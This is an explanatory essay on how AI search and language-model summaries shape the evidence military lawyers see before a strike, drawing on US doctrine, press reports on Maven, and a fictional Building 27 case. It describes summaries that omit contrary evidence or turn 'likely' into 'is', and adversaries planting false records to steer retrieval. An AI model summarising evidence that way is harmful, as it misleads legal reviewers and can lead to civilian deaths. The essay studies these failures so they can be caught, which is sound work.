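# AI Selection and Summary of Evidence for the Legal Review of Military Targets

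## The target file, its legal review and the AI tools now in use

Before a planned military strike, analysts assemble a target file that records what the proposed target is, why the armed force may attack it, which sources support that view and how much civilian harm to expect. A military lawyer, called the legal adviser, then advises the commander on whether the strike would be lawful, and the commander decides. The adviser usually knows the target only through the file and whatever the analysts can add.

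Software has long helped analysts store and find the records behind such files. By 2026 it included large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can answer questions about a collection of documents and draft summaries of them. Such software is a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. It can still shape the legal advice if it leaves out contrary evidence, such as a sign that families had moved into a disused barracks. The lawyer can challenge a weak report in the file but would not see the evidence that was left out.

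### From nomination to approval

The United States publishes its targeting procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which is still the current edition according to *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, an analysis by the US watchdog group POGO. The procedure has six phases, which may overlap. The commander sets objectives, the staff develop and rank targets, specialists match weapons to them, the commander approves a list and assigns forces, units carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the results. Most of the work on the target file falls between the second and fourth phases.

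A target file begins with a nomination. In US doctrine a target is something that performs a function for the adversary, so analysts first have to establish what that function is. They open an electronic target folder, the American name for the target file, which is a set of web pages and links containing intelligence, planning and legal information on the target. If the databases have nothing, analysts can request information from other offices or ask for new surveillance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01*, the companion manual on target development, has an appendix on the folder's structure and a sample checklist. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* describes guidelines for citing sources in the folder, which has to show that a building is, for example, an insurgent weapons cache and not a shop full of civilians.

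Two checks follow, called vetting and validation. In vetting, outside agencies such as the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency assess whether the analysts have identified the target correctly. In validation, a board assesses whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may use force. Vetting is optional under the 2018 manual. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of misidentification or a possible civilian use, on the ground that vetting every target would overburden the agencies. An agency's doubts about the identification do not bind the commander. As written, the procedure therefore allows a target to reach the validation board without anyone outside the command having checked its identification.

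Validated targets go on a joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply to them. A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. Specialists choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides. Otherwise, the joint force commander approves, amends or rejects a prioritised list of targets.

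NATO defines a target more broadly than the United States does, a difference the United States recorded in a reservation to a recent edition of *AJP-3.9*, the alliance's targeting doctrine. NATO's definition covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means to produce a physical or psychological effect, including a change in people's attitudes. An American file has to show that the target performs a function for the enemy, whereas a NATO file could start from the effect the commander wants. The law of war limits lethal attack under either definition. In a reservation to an earlier edition, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany noted that the alliance may put a place on the no-strike list for policy reasons alone, so attacking it would not always break the law. A lawyer who knows only that a building is on the list therefore cannot tell whether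 it was listed for legal or policy reasons.

### What the legal adviser checks, and from what

Three rules of the law of war govern most of the advice. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to take feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

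The legal review depends on facts that go out of date. The Joint Chiefs give the example of a school or museum that becomes a military objective when enemy troops take up position in it, and may stop being one when they leave. A true report with the wrong date can therefore support the wrong legal answer.

Strike review also differs from weapon review, which takes place before a force adopts a weapon and determines whether international law prohibits its use in some or all circumstances. Strike review concerns a particular target on a particular day, and a bomb that passed weapon review can still hit the wrong building.

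In the United States, a commander's legal adviser is the staff judge advocate. Under the 2018 manual, this officer reviews the selection of targets and the assignment of forces, must be immediately available, and should be consulted at every level of command. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, judge advocates help build target lists and review targets, tactics and weapons, but the commander makes the final decision. The U.S. Air Force's *Lawyers provide operational advice to commanders* describes judge advocates in an air operations centre as one of several groups of specialists who must agree before a bomb is dropped.

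It is less clear what the lawyer gets to read. The manual's two passages on the staff judge advocate list the lawyer's duties but not the papers the lawyer must receive, and practice has varied. According to the US Army's legal branch, the JAG Corps, lawyers in the 1999 Kosovo campaign examined detailed pictures of each potential target and its surroundings, wrote a preliminary analysis, and drew up questions for a joint session with the other staff. A lawyer who wants a newer image or the report behind a claim would normally depend on the analysts to find it, or to request it if nobody has it yet.

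A legal adviser may see much less evidence. *Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2017), a set of teaching slides, includes a sample card for a strike on a headquarters. It gives a target number, the bomb, the desired effect, a restriction to night attack and a casualty estimate, apparently 250 by day and 12 by night. The evidence takes up one line, which names two kinds of source, human informants and intercepted signals. The card does not show how many reports there were, how old they were or whether any of them disagreed. It is a classroom example, and a real adviser may well have had the full folder too, but it shows that evidence can be condensed this much without AI. US doctrine includes a similar step, in which staff condense completed folders into target briefs for the planners.

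People were filtering and summarising evidence for commanders and lawyers long before language models existed. They left things out too, but an analyst who wrote a brief can at least answer questions about what she omitted. Software changes who or what does the filtering, how much of it happens at once, and whether anyone can explain an omission afterwards.

In a 2018 appendix on automation, the Joint Chiefs encouraged commanders to automate the targeting cycle where they could, but warned about weather data passed from one machine to another. The person who finally uses the data may not understand their weaknesses or know whether a forecaster has looked at them, and may base a decision on expired information. The same worry applies, with more at stake, to a machine-written summary of who lives in a building.

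### When the strike is urgent

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become reachable, during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. The staff find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose a weapon, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence but accept less detail. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. If the aircraft that finds the target can also attack it, coordination and approval may be reduced much further.

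The two categories overlap. Some targets are "on call", meaning that staff have planned the attack and are waiting for the target to appear. Others are already on a list but come up earlier than expected. In both cases the lawyer may have an old file with a new location, and it is useful to ask what has changed since the file was last checked. For a target that nobody anticipated, there may be no file beyond what staff can put together in the time available. A fast search tool can help most with these targets, but a bad search is also least likely to be noticed.

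### What the tools do

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object to treating military AI as one thing. The target file is a good example of the problem, because several different programs may contribute to it. Some fuse data, combining satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted messages and social media posts on one map or in one record. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles and buildings. Other programs rank possible targets or propose a weapon for each. Language models answer questions in plain English and draft text. Errors from any of these programs can end up in the same paragraph of the file, and each would need a different remedy.

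Palantir, a US software company, sells a product called MetaConstellation that combines many of these functions. Wood and colleagues report the company's claim that it fuses sensor data, alerts users when conditions they have set are met, and lets them ask questions in ordinary language. They also complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. Almost all public information about these systems calls for similar caution.

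The record is patchier outside the United States. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites press reporting that Lavender, an Israeli system, recommended targets and that operators often treated its recommendations as if a person had made the decision. Clearview AI, an American company, has offered Ukraine a face-recognition service that it says draws on two billion images from Russian social media; Wood and colleagues call its reliability unclear. A trade article reposted by SoylentNews (2026) names two Russian AI platforms, Platform-GNS and Avtomat, that take in data from the war in Ukraine. These sources do not establish what, if anything, a Russian or Ukrainian lawyer sees before a strike.

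### Maven Smart System

The best-documented tool is Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by labelling drone footage. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), drawing on Palantir's public demonstrations, reports that the platform takes in data from more than 150 sources, draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and recommends a weapon for each target. NATO acquired a version in March 2025.

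More than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, September 2026). Earlier counts are hard to reconcile. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, four times the number two years earlier, which implies about 5,000 in early 2024. But a Palantir executive told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. Perhaps one source counted accounts and the other counted people who logged in.

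Maven has also absorbed other software. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as putting the number of systems it replaced at "six, eight, ten". Stanley had earlier described staff moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems before a strike. These transfers were slow, but someone might have noticed a mistake while making them.

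The platform also sits within operations rather than intelligence. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the history of Project Maven, says that the marine colonel who drove the programme wanted to bypass the intelligence branch and deliver AI straight to operators, because he had seen good intelligence fail to reach the people who needed it. But intelligence staff vet targets, so bypassing their branch can also mean that fewer of them are involved.

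### Which language models are inside it

Three kinds of evidence bear on this, and they do not carry the same weight.

The reports about Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, first appeared in the press. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites several unnamed sources for the claim that tools such as Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Manson, drawing on her own reporting, said Claude did the same inside Maven. The US command responsible for the war publicly confirmed only that its forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools".

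In June 2026 Stanley declared under oath to a federal court that Maven's workflows with frontier models had helped US forces deliver "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". He credited the government version of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with greatly increased efficiency, as Gungor (2026) reported in *Pentagon reveals Musk’s Grok AI used in Iran war*. The oath gives his statement some weight, but he was arguing that the military needed an xAI data centre whose power supply was threatened by the lawsuit. In the quoted passages he does not specify whether Grok searched records, ranked targets, wrote summaries or did a later clerical task.

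The latest official account dates from September 2026, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago", after a contract dispute with the company. He said that Maven's users had seen newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and liked them better, and that they found Grok much faster, though neither comment was about accuracy. Vincent (2026) reported the remarks in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The remarks officially confirm that Maven had used Anthropic's models and indicate that it now uses ChatGPT and Grok.

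Two other lists of models are easy to mistake for evidence about Maven. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, but an award does not mean that a company's models are used in a targeting system. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) covers three models that run on GenAI.mil, a separate portal for general use.

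Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions", and Palantir, the vendor, also maintains that people select and approve the targets. Both statements can be true even if software selects what those people read. In a quotation carried by SoylentNews, the director of the agency that ran Maven in March 2026 predicted that month that by June the agency would begin sending commands "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involvement in producing or distributing it.

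### The case for using them

Military staffs collect far more data than they can read. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the US bombing of Iran in 2025, has said that the pace of operations in Afghanistan depended partly on how fast people could gather and analyse data. He says AI presents hundreds of thousands of data points to the commander in a more coherent form. This could help a legal adviser as much as a planner. The only report that mentions a clinic may be in files that no analyst had time to open, and a search that takes seconds might find it.

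The other half of the argument is cross-checking. US target lists, no-strike lists and the text of target folders share one national database, so a program can compare every proposed target with the no-strike list and repeat the check whenever the list changes. People do this too, but they get tired and work on one file at a time. The check is only as reliable as the list. In an interview with Lyngaas that touched on the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Gary Corn, a former military lawyer for the Joint Chiefs, made the general point that AI, like people, is only as good as the data it can draw on.

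The figures that supporters quote mostly measure output. Tom's Hardware repeats a report that about 20 people with Maven matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but this comparison doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct. One older result does measure accuracy. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. Those tests concerned image recognition, which has had years to improve, and they have no bearing on how well a language model summarises a file.

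US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign, or one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long a lawyer had for each target, because several lawyers can work in parallel. Much of the review may also have taken place months earlier, since US commands keep target folders ready for their war plans. However, Kurilla said the system he built could "dynamically" strike over a thousand targets a day. If he meant the word in its doctrinal sense, many of those targets would have gone through the shorter process, with less detail in the file.

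## How software selects the records that reach a reviewer

When an analyst searches for information about a proposed target, the records the search tool returns depend on which databases it can reach, how it links records to one place or person, how it turns text into numbers, how it compares those numbers with the question to score each record, and how many records it keeps. A record lost at any of these steps does not enter the target file.

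A fictional case makes the steps easier to follow. Building 27 is a two-storey block in an old army compound, and analysts have nominated it as a militia barracks. The force holds 200 records that mention the compound or its surroundings, and 30 of them bear on whether it may attack the building. Twenty-four support the nomination, among them photographs of trucks, intercepted talk about pay and an informant's report. The other six are contrary evidence:

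- a drone operator's note of washing lines and children in the yard
- an aid agency's log of food deliveries to displaced families
- a health office's vaccination list that includes the address
- an image analyst's remark about a new playground
- a resident's online photographs of a wedding
- an intercepted call in which a soldier says his company left the barracks in May

### Which databases the search can reach

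The US Defense Intelligence Agency runs the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the national database that holds the target and no-strike lists. It dates from the 1980s, and staff often update it by hand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still describes MIDB as the authoritative source for those lists and for basic information on installations and population centres. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that hundreds of other military tools draw on it. A mistake in MIDB can therefore appear in many tools, and an analyst who checks one tool against another may be comparing two copies of the same entry.

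Much of what a lawyer would want to know is kept outside MIDB. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) reports that MIDB had too little capacity for all the information that forces needed and contained no publicly available information, so it would not have held the wedding photographs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) instructs analysts to put drone video and tactical reports that MIDB cannot hold into the individual target folder, so a search of MIDB alone would also miss the drone operator's note. People familiar with the systems told the Los Angeles Times that at least two tools in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically had no link to the targeting database, and that this gap kept a 2019 remark about a site in Minab from reaching commanders.

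Permissions can narrow the search further. DIA is building a successor to MIDB in which administrators can set access for each person and device, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). Such limits can help protect informants, whom a report can expose. But an analyst and a lawyer with different permissions could type the same question and get different records, and neither would know unless the tool showed a notice that it had withheld something.

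The successor is the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS, which DIA began developing in 2018. DIA wants it to take in text, images, signals and public information, and to automate much of the updating. Defense One reported in 2024 that full operation had slipped by about a year, to 2026. According to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*, the programme's chief later said MARS was on track for early 2026, after which MIDB would close. But in June 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that both systems were in use and that the full switch was years behind schedule. DIA had planned only limited software improvements to MIDB during the transition, so the delay prolongs reliance on a database that DIA had decided not to modernise.

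MARS would connect more sources, but it could also bring in more bad records. GAO warned that DIA meant to let anyone in the defence intelligence community add or update records, without a clear way to check them all in time. It also judged the technology immature, both for automating the work and for validating the algorithms in a way that analysts could understand. The tools that draw on the database also need work, and the Joint Staff estimated that modernising three targeting systems to use everything MARS would offer would cost $155 million. GAO closed its only recommendation after DIA issued a plan in June 2021, but that recommendation was about consulting users, so its closure doesn't show that DIA has solved the problems with record quality or automation.

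### Records that are out of date

A connected database can still describe a building as it was ten years ago. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that in the mid-2010s some US target data on Syria were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies took more than a year to update several thousand outdated targets there.

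Part of the delay comes from the correction process. Under the 2016 manual, an analyst who spots a discrepancy in MIDB sends a change request to the organisation responsible for the record, and only authorised accounts can alter the controlled part of the database. This protects good records from careless edits, but it also means that someone who notices a playground at a site recorded as "barracks" usually cannot change the entry.

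A remark on a target can have a much later date than the evidence behind it. Each remark carries a "date of last information", which the manual defines as the date when someone created or revised the remark. If an analyst rewords Building 27's description in 2026, working from a 2016 photograph, the remark gets a 2026 date, and a search limited to the past year would return it as current.

Software can at least flag old entries. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts for information that needed rechecking. Analysts reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left many fixed sites for later. That order makes sense for targets that can move, such as missile launchers, but it can delay checks on fixed sites whose use has changed, such as a barracks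 that has become a home. Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon announced a similar effort in June 2026. This use of AI seems to me too modest to attract much attention, but it directly addresses the problem of outdated entries, provided that someone acts on the alerts.

### Matching records to one place or person

The software must next determine which records concern the same target. US practice gives each target a unique identifier and ties all its data to that identifier. If a building has two identifiers, its records are split between them. The 2016 manual tells staff to look for overlapping site outlines, duplicate records and separate entries that should be combined into one installation. If the truck sightings are filed under one identifier for Building 27 and the food deliveries under another, a reviewer who searches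 only one of them will see evidence of a barracks or of a shelter, but not both.

Software can also attach records to the wrong building. The manual distinguishes a facility, such as a single building, from an installation, which is a group of related facilities. An informant who reports armed guards "at the compound" may have seen them outside Building 26. If a program assigns the report to every building in the compound, it treats one vague observation as evidence against all of them.

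Buildings with more than one use are also difficult to record, because each entry has one code for its main function. If militia members sleep upstairs and a clinic operates downstairs, analysts can choose a single function for the whole building or create separate records. A single code may hide the clinic, but if the clinic has its own record, a search for the barracks may not return it.

Aliases cause the equivalent problem for people. Under the manual, analysts should list at least the better-known ones, so a report under an obscure nickname may never be linked to the others. Analysts should also treat an online account as a separate target until they are reasonably certain who is behind it, since it could belong to one person, several people or an organisation. A program that merges records because two names look alike would skip that check.

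### How an uncertain detection becomes a fact

Text search can find a photograph only through the words attached to it, and those words may come from an image-recognition model. The model typically draws a box around an object and gives it a label and a score, such as "military truck, 0.62". An analyst might then write "military trucks in the yard of Building 27" and leave out the score. A second analyst reads that sentence and writes that the militia keeps vehicles there. The database now has two statements that appear to agree, but both are based on the same uncertain label.

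MIDB has a confidence field, which defaults to "Truth Cannot Be Judged" unless an analyst sets it by hand. That default is sensible, but it helps the lawyer only if the search tool retrieves the field along with the text.

Keeping the model's score would not be enough either, because a score of 0.62 means a 62% chance of a truck only if someone has checked the model's scores against reality in similar conditions. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time while its confidence score was 90%, according to Military Times, which cites what the general responsible for Air Force surveillance told Defense One. He blamed the training data.

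The sources differ on what Maven's early recognition rate of 60% covers. Just Security applies it to tanks. Military Times, citing Pentagon data reported by Bloomberg in 2024, applies it to objects generally and says the rate fell below 30% in any bad weather or poor visibility, not only in snow.

Neither account makes clear whether the 60% is recall, the share of the tanks present that the software found, or precision, the share of its "tank" labels that were right. The difference matters to a lawyer because software with low precision puts other objects, such as buses, into the file as tanks. The figures are also old, and the Pentagon's 2026 statements about users, speed and munitions do not update them. A useful new figure would have to specify the objects, the weather and the type of error.

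### Turning text into vectors

Keyword search is one of two common ways to search records once they exist as text. It looks for words that the query and a record share. A widely used formula called BM25 gives more weight to rare words than to common ones, so a match on "vaccination" counts for more than a match on "building". Keyword search works well when the analyst guesses the right words, but it can miss a record that says "lorry" when the query says "truck".

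Dense retrieval tries to match meanings. The software cuts each record into passages, and an embedding model, a neural network trained for the purpose, converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training pushes texts with related meanings towards similar vectors. The model converts the question in the same way, and the software compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

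cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction affects the score. A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. With two numbers per vector instead of a thousand, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (5, 0) scores 15/25, or 0.60, and ranks lower.

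This formula does not check whether a passage is true, recent or from a reliable source. Public accounts of Maven do not make clear how much of its search works this way, and the experiments described below used encyclopaedia articles, medical papers and similar material. Their percentages are therefore not error rates for military tools, but the weaknesses they found could still affect any tool that ranks records by similarity.

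### What similarity scores miss

The wording of the question is the first thing that affects which records the software selects. "Show militia activity at Building 27" presupposes that there is some, and its vector will tend to lie closer to passages about militias, weapons and barracks than to a vaccination list. Civilian records are more likely to be retrieved if the question is "Who uses Building 27, and for what?" An analyst who has spent a week building the case for a target may well type the first version without noticing the difference.

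The embedding model can add its own bias. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrieval models pairs of passages that differed only in the answer they contained. They first measured which answer each model scored as more likely, then found that passages with that answer consistently ranked higher. This held even when the passage was about the wrong relation. For example, a question about where someone was born could bring up a passage about where he died because it named the expected city. They did not test leading questions, but a model that associates old army compounds with soldiers could push the results in the same direction as the analyst's wording.

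Contrary evidence is also hard to find because its wording is often very different from that of the claim it contradicts. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a study of medical questions, describes how dense retrieval fails to distinguish passages that support a claim from passages that are only on the same topic. Contradicting passages were rare and worded differently from supporting ones. The study's system therefore searched for them separately, retrieving 1,000 candidates instead of 100 and filtering for 23 common ways of expressing a negative.

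*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested the opposite situation, in which the contradicting document is almost identical to the original. The researchers edited documents to support the reverse of what they had said and left the surrounding text alone. BM25 distinguished the originals from the edited versions better than the two dense retrievers did. Difficulty in telling such texts apart could help in the case of Building 27, because "The company has left the barracks" should rank close to "the company is in the barracks", and a search for one may well bring up the other. The food log resembles neither sentence and could rank far below both.

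Ranking by similarity is no better at telling old records from new ones. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a study of the stores in which AI agents keep facts for later use, tested six embedding models on pairs of contradictory facts, one current and one outdated. The models ranked the current fact first in 45.7% to 55.7% of pairs, about as often as chance would. The largest model was not the best, which suggests that using a larger one will not fix the problem. A tool can sort by date instead, but the date field in MIDB may show only when someone last edited the remark.

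### Where the cut-off falls

Neither a lawyer nor a language model can read every record, so the software usually keeps only the k highest-scoring ones, where k is a setting that someone has to choose. The software leaves out the record ranked k + 1 even if that record scored almost the same as the one above it.

Suppose the earlier steps have all gone well for Building 27, so all 200 records are in one connected store under the right identifier. The analyst asks about militia activity with k set to 30, and the tool returns 24 relevant records and six irrelevant ones. The only contrary record it returns is the intercepted call, which shares the words "company" and "barracks" with the records that support the nomination.

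| Records on Building 27 | In the store | Returned | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting the nomination | 24 | 23 | 96% |
| Contrary evidence | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| All relevant records | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Irrelevant records | 170 | 6 | |

Overall recall is 24 out of 30, or 80%. Precision is the same because the tool happened to return 30 records, which is also the number of relevant ones. A supplier could honestly report both figures, and they would sound respectable. But recall on contrary evidence is only one in six, or 17%. Supporting records outnumber contrary ones by four to one in the store and by 23 to one in the results, so the lawyer would see a strong case with a single phone call that doesn't fit.

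This doesn't show in the average because there are few contrary records. A tool that missed all six could still reach 80% recall by finding the other 24. Fixing this has to start with counting contrary evidence separately, which requires someone to check at least a sample of the 170 discarded records.

Raising k, the number of passages returned, retrieves more of the needed evidence but also more irrelevant passages. *AuthTrace* (2026) tested retrieval from collections of writing by a single author, where many passages resemble each other in style and topic. Raising k from 5 to 15 increased recall of the needed evidence from 67.2% to 76.7% but reduced precision from 20.8% to 9.9%. The language model given these results still answered better, with its correctness score rising from 54.8 to 61.4, so the added irrelevant passages did less harm than the missing evidence had.

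A human reader may be less tolerant of irrelevant records. If the analyst doubled k to 60 and the tool then found all 30 relevant records on Building 27, half of what it returned would be irrelevant. For one building, the extra 30 records might take an hour to read, and it would be hard to persuade me that a strike could not wait that long. For a thousand targets a day, there would be 30,000 more records to read each day, and commanders would probably want to keep k at 30.

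A higher cut-off may also fail to reach the missing records. *Causal Memory Policy* examined 18 pieces of required evidence that Mem0, a memory program for AI agents, never retrieved. Their cosine scores all lay between 0.4475 and 0.5977, but their ranks ran from 15 to 296, in stores that held 291 records on average. Records with similar scores could therefore rank near the top or near the bottom. Having a second model re-score the candidates recovered between 10% and 33% of the possible gain in recall, depending on the dataset. A method that considered what it had already picked and looked for what was still missing recovered 95%. In a target file, such a method would select the first record about food over the tenth photograph of a truck.

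Test results can overstate how well a search tool works if the testers have already narrowed down the records. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared searches of preselected evidence with searches of full collections, using three sets of claims, and found the needed evidence harder to recover from the full collections. No search method was consistently best. In the full collections, keyword search gave the most accurate verdicts on two of the sets, at 66% and 38%, and dense retrieval on the third, at 63.4%. A military buyer would therefore learn little from a demonstration on a small, clean folder, and more from testing several methods on a collection as large and disorganized as its own.

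### Conflicting and planted documents

Some records are false, and an adversary may have written them to deceive. A force that collects social media posts and informants' reports gives its enemy a way to put material into its databases. False material could make a home look like a barracks, or the reverse. Several accounts repeating the same false story could also push a single true report below the cut-off.

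Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tested what language models do when such documents are among the results. They built 500 questions, each with one to three correct answers and up to three documents supporting each answer. They then added up to two documents in which they had replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, and up to two that were irrelevant or of poor quality. Each question had an average of 5.53 documents, of which 1.70 were false or useless. The models had to give every valid answer and leave out the false ones.

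The best standard method, using Meta's Llama 3.3 model, scored 32.6 out of 100 for exact matches. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well score higher. The task was strict because a response had to handle ambiguity, falsehood and noise at once. The test started with the documents already selected, so it measured how models answer from conflicting evidence, not how often a search would retrieve a planted record.

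Wang and colleagues also tried giving each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies debated the answer over several rounds, and another component combined the results. This kept an answer with many sources from overriding one with a single source, and it raised accuracy by up to 15.8 percentage points on an existing test of resistance to misinformation. It did not close the gap on their own test. The researchers varied the support for each answer only between one and three documents, and the standard methods did worse as that support became more uneven. The results for Building 27 are more uneven still, with 23 records against the soldier's call.

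## How a machine-written summary changes the evidence

After a search returns records, an analyst can ask a language model to condense them for the legal adviser. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) describes two similar early uses. Osiris, a tool built by the CIA, writes annotated summaries of open sources for thousands of US intelligence analysts. At a programming event, a US Pacific Air Forces team used language models to summarise incoming mission reports for commanders, a job that takes several people weeks by hand. The article warns that invented content in a wartime summary could be catastrophic if senior decision-makers rely on it. A summary can also mislead a lawyer in ways that are less well known than invention and mostly harder to notice.

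### How a model writes a summary

The software first joins the analyst's request and the retrieved records into one long text, called the prompt. The model divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a score for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. The usual formula for turning the scores into probabilities is:

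p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose that after "Building 27" the model gives "is" a score of 2, "was" a score of 1, and every other word a far lower score. At a temperature of 0.7, it writes "is" 81% of the time and "was" 19% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "is" approaches 100%, even if "was" is the right word.

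Training makes a model more likely to write statements that the records support. But the process that generates a summary has no step that compares a finished sentence with the records, so a developer who wants this check has to add it.

The model also has very little room for each record. If the 30 records returned for Building 27 average 150 words, a 150-word summary allows five words per record. A human writer would have to leave out nearly everything too, so the important question is whether the missing material would have changed the legal advice. When a collection is too long for one prompt, software may summarise it in batches and then summarise the summaries. If a word such as "possibly" has a 90% chance of being kept in each round, it has an 81% chance of being kept through both.

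### One intercepted call, summarised twice

The search for militia activity at Building 27 found only one of the six contrary records. Suppose that it reads as follows:

> In a call intercepted on 9 June, a man, probably a soldier, tells a relative that his company left the barracks in May. He does not name the barracks. The analyst comments that it is likely Building 27, because the man's phone was often near it until May.

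Suppose also that the 23 supporting records consist of 14 photographs of trucks, taken on two days in March; five intercepted calls about pay, made between February and April; and four written reports that all go back to one informant, who visited in April. In July the analyst asks for a summary. A faithful one might be:

> Militia troops probably used Building 27 until at least April. The evidence is photographs of trucks taken on two days in March, five calls about pay, and one informant. In June a man who was probably a soldier said his company had left its barracks in May. An analyst thinks he likely meant Building 27. None of these records shows the militia there after April.

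The same records could also produce this:

> Building 27 is a militia barracks. Imagery, intercepted calls and four human-source reports confirm that troops and trucks are based there. Armed guards control the entrance. Recent calls were about soldiers' pay and the movement of a company.

The second version is shorter and easier to act on, and a busy reader might well prefer it. Everything in it except the guards comes from a real record, but it gives the lawyer no reason to ask whether anyone from the militia is in the building in July.

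### Omission

The misleading summary omits the month the company left and the fact that the supporting evidence stops in April. Either detail would probably lead a lawyer to ask for a newer photograph.

A summary could also leave out the call and describe the other records accurately. The lawyer could then compare every sentence with its source and find no error, which is why omission is the hardest change for a reader to see. Only someone who has read the records, or who knows enough about the building to expect the missing information, could notice the gap.

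A summary is particularly likely to omit or underplay a single contrary record. If 23 of 24 relevant records share a theme, a writer trying to cover the main points will naturally give that theme more room. This is sensible in most summaries, but in a target file the one exception can decide the legal question, and a model given only a general instruction to cover the main points has not been told this.

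### How "likely" becomes "is"

US intelligence agencies have a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their standards for analysis, gives two equivalent terms for each of seven ranges of probability:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
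| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale stops at 99%, so stating that a building "is" a barracks expresses more certainty than the scale's strongest term. If analysts correctly describe 100 buildings as "likely" barracks, about 20 to 45 of them will be something else. A summary that drops "likely" and calls all 100 "barracks" hides this uncertainty from the lawyer.

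The change can happen over several steps. An analyst writes that Building 27 is "likely a militia barracks". A model asked for a briefing gives the paragraph the heading "Militia barracks, Building 27", because headings are usually noun phrases and rarely express doubt. A second summary may then take its wording from the heading and omit "likely", although nobody decided to remove it.

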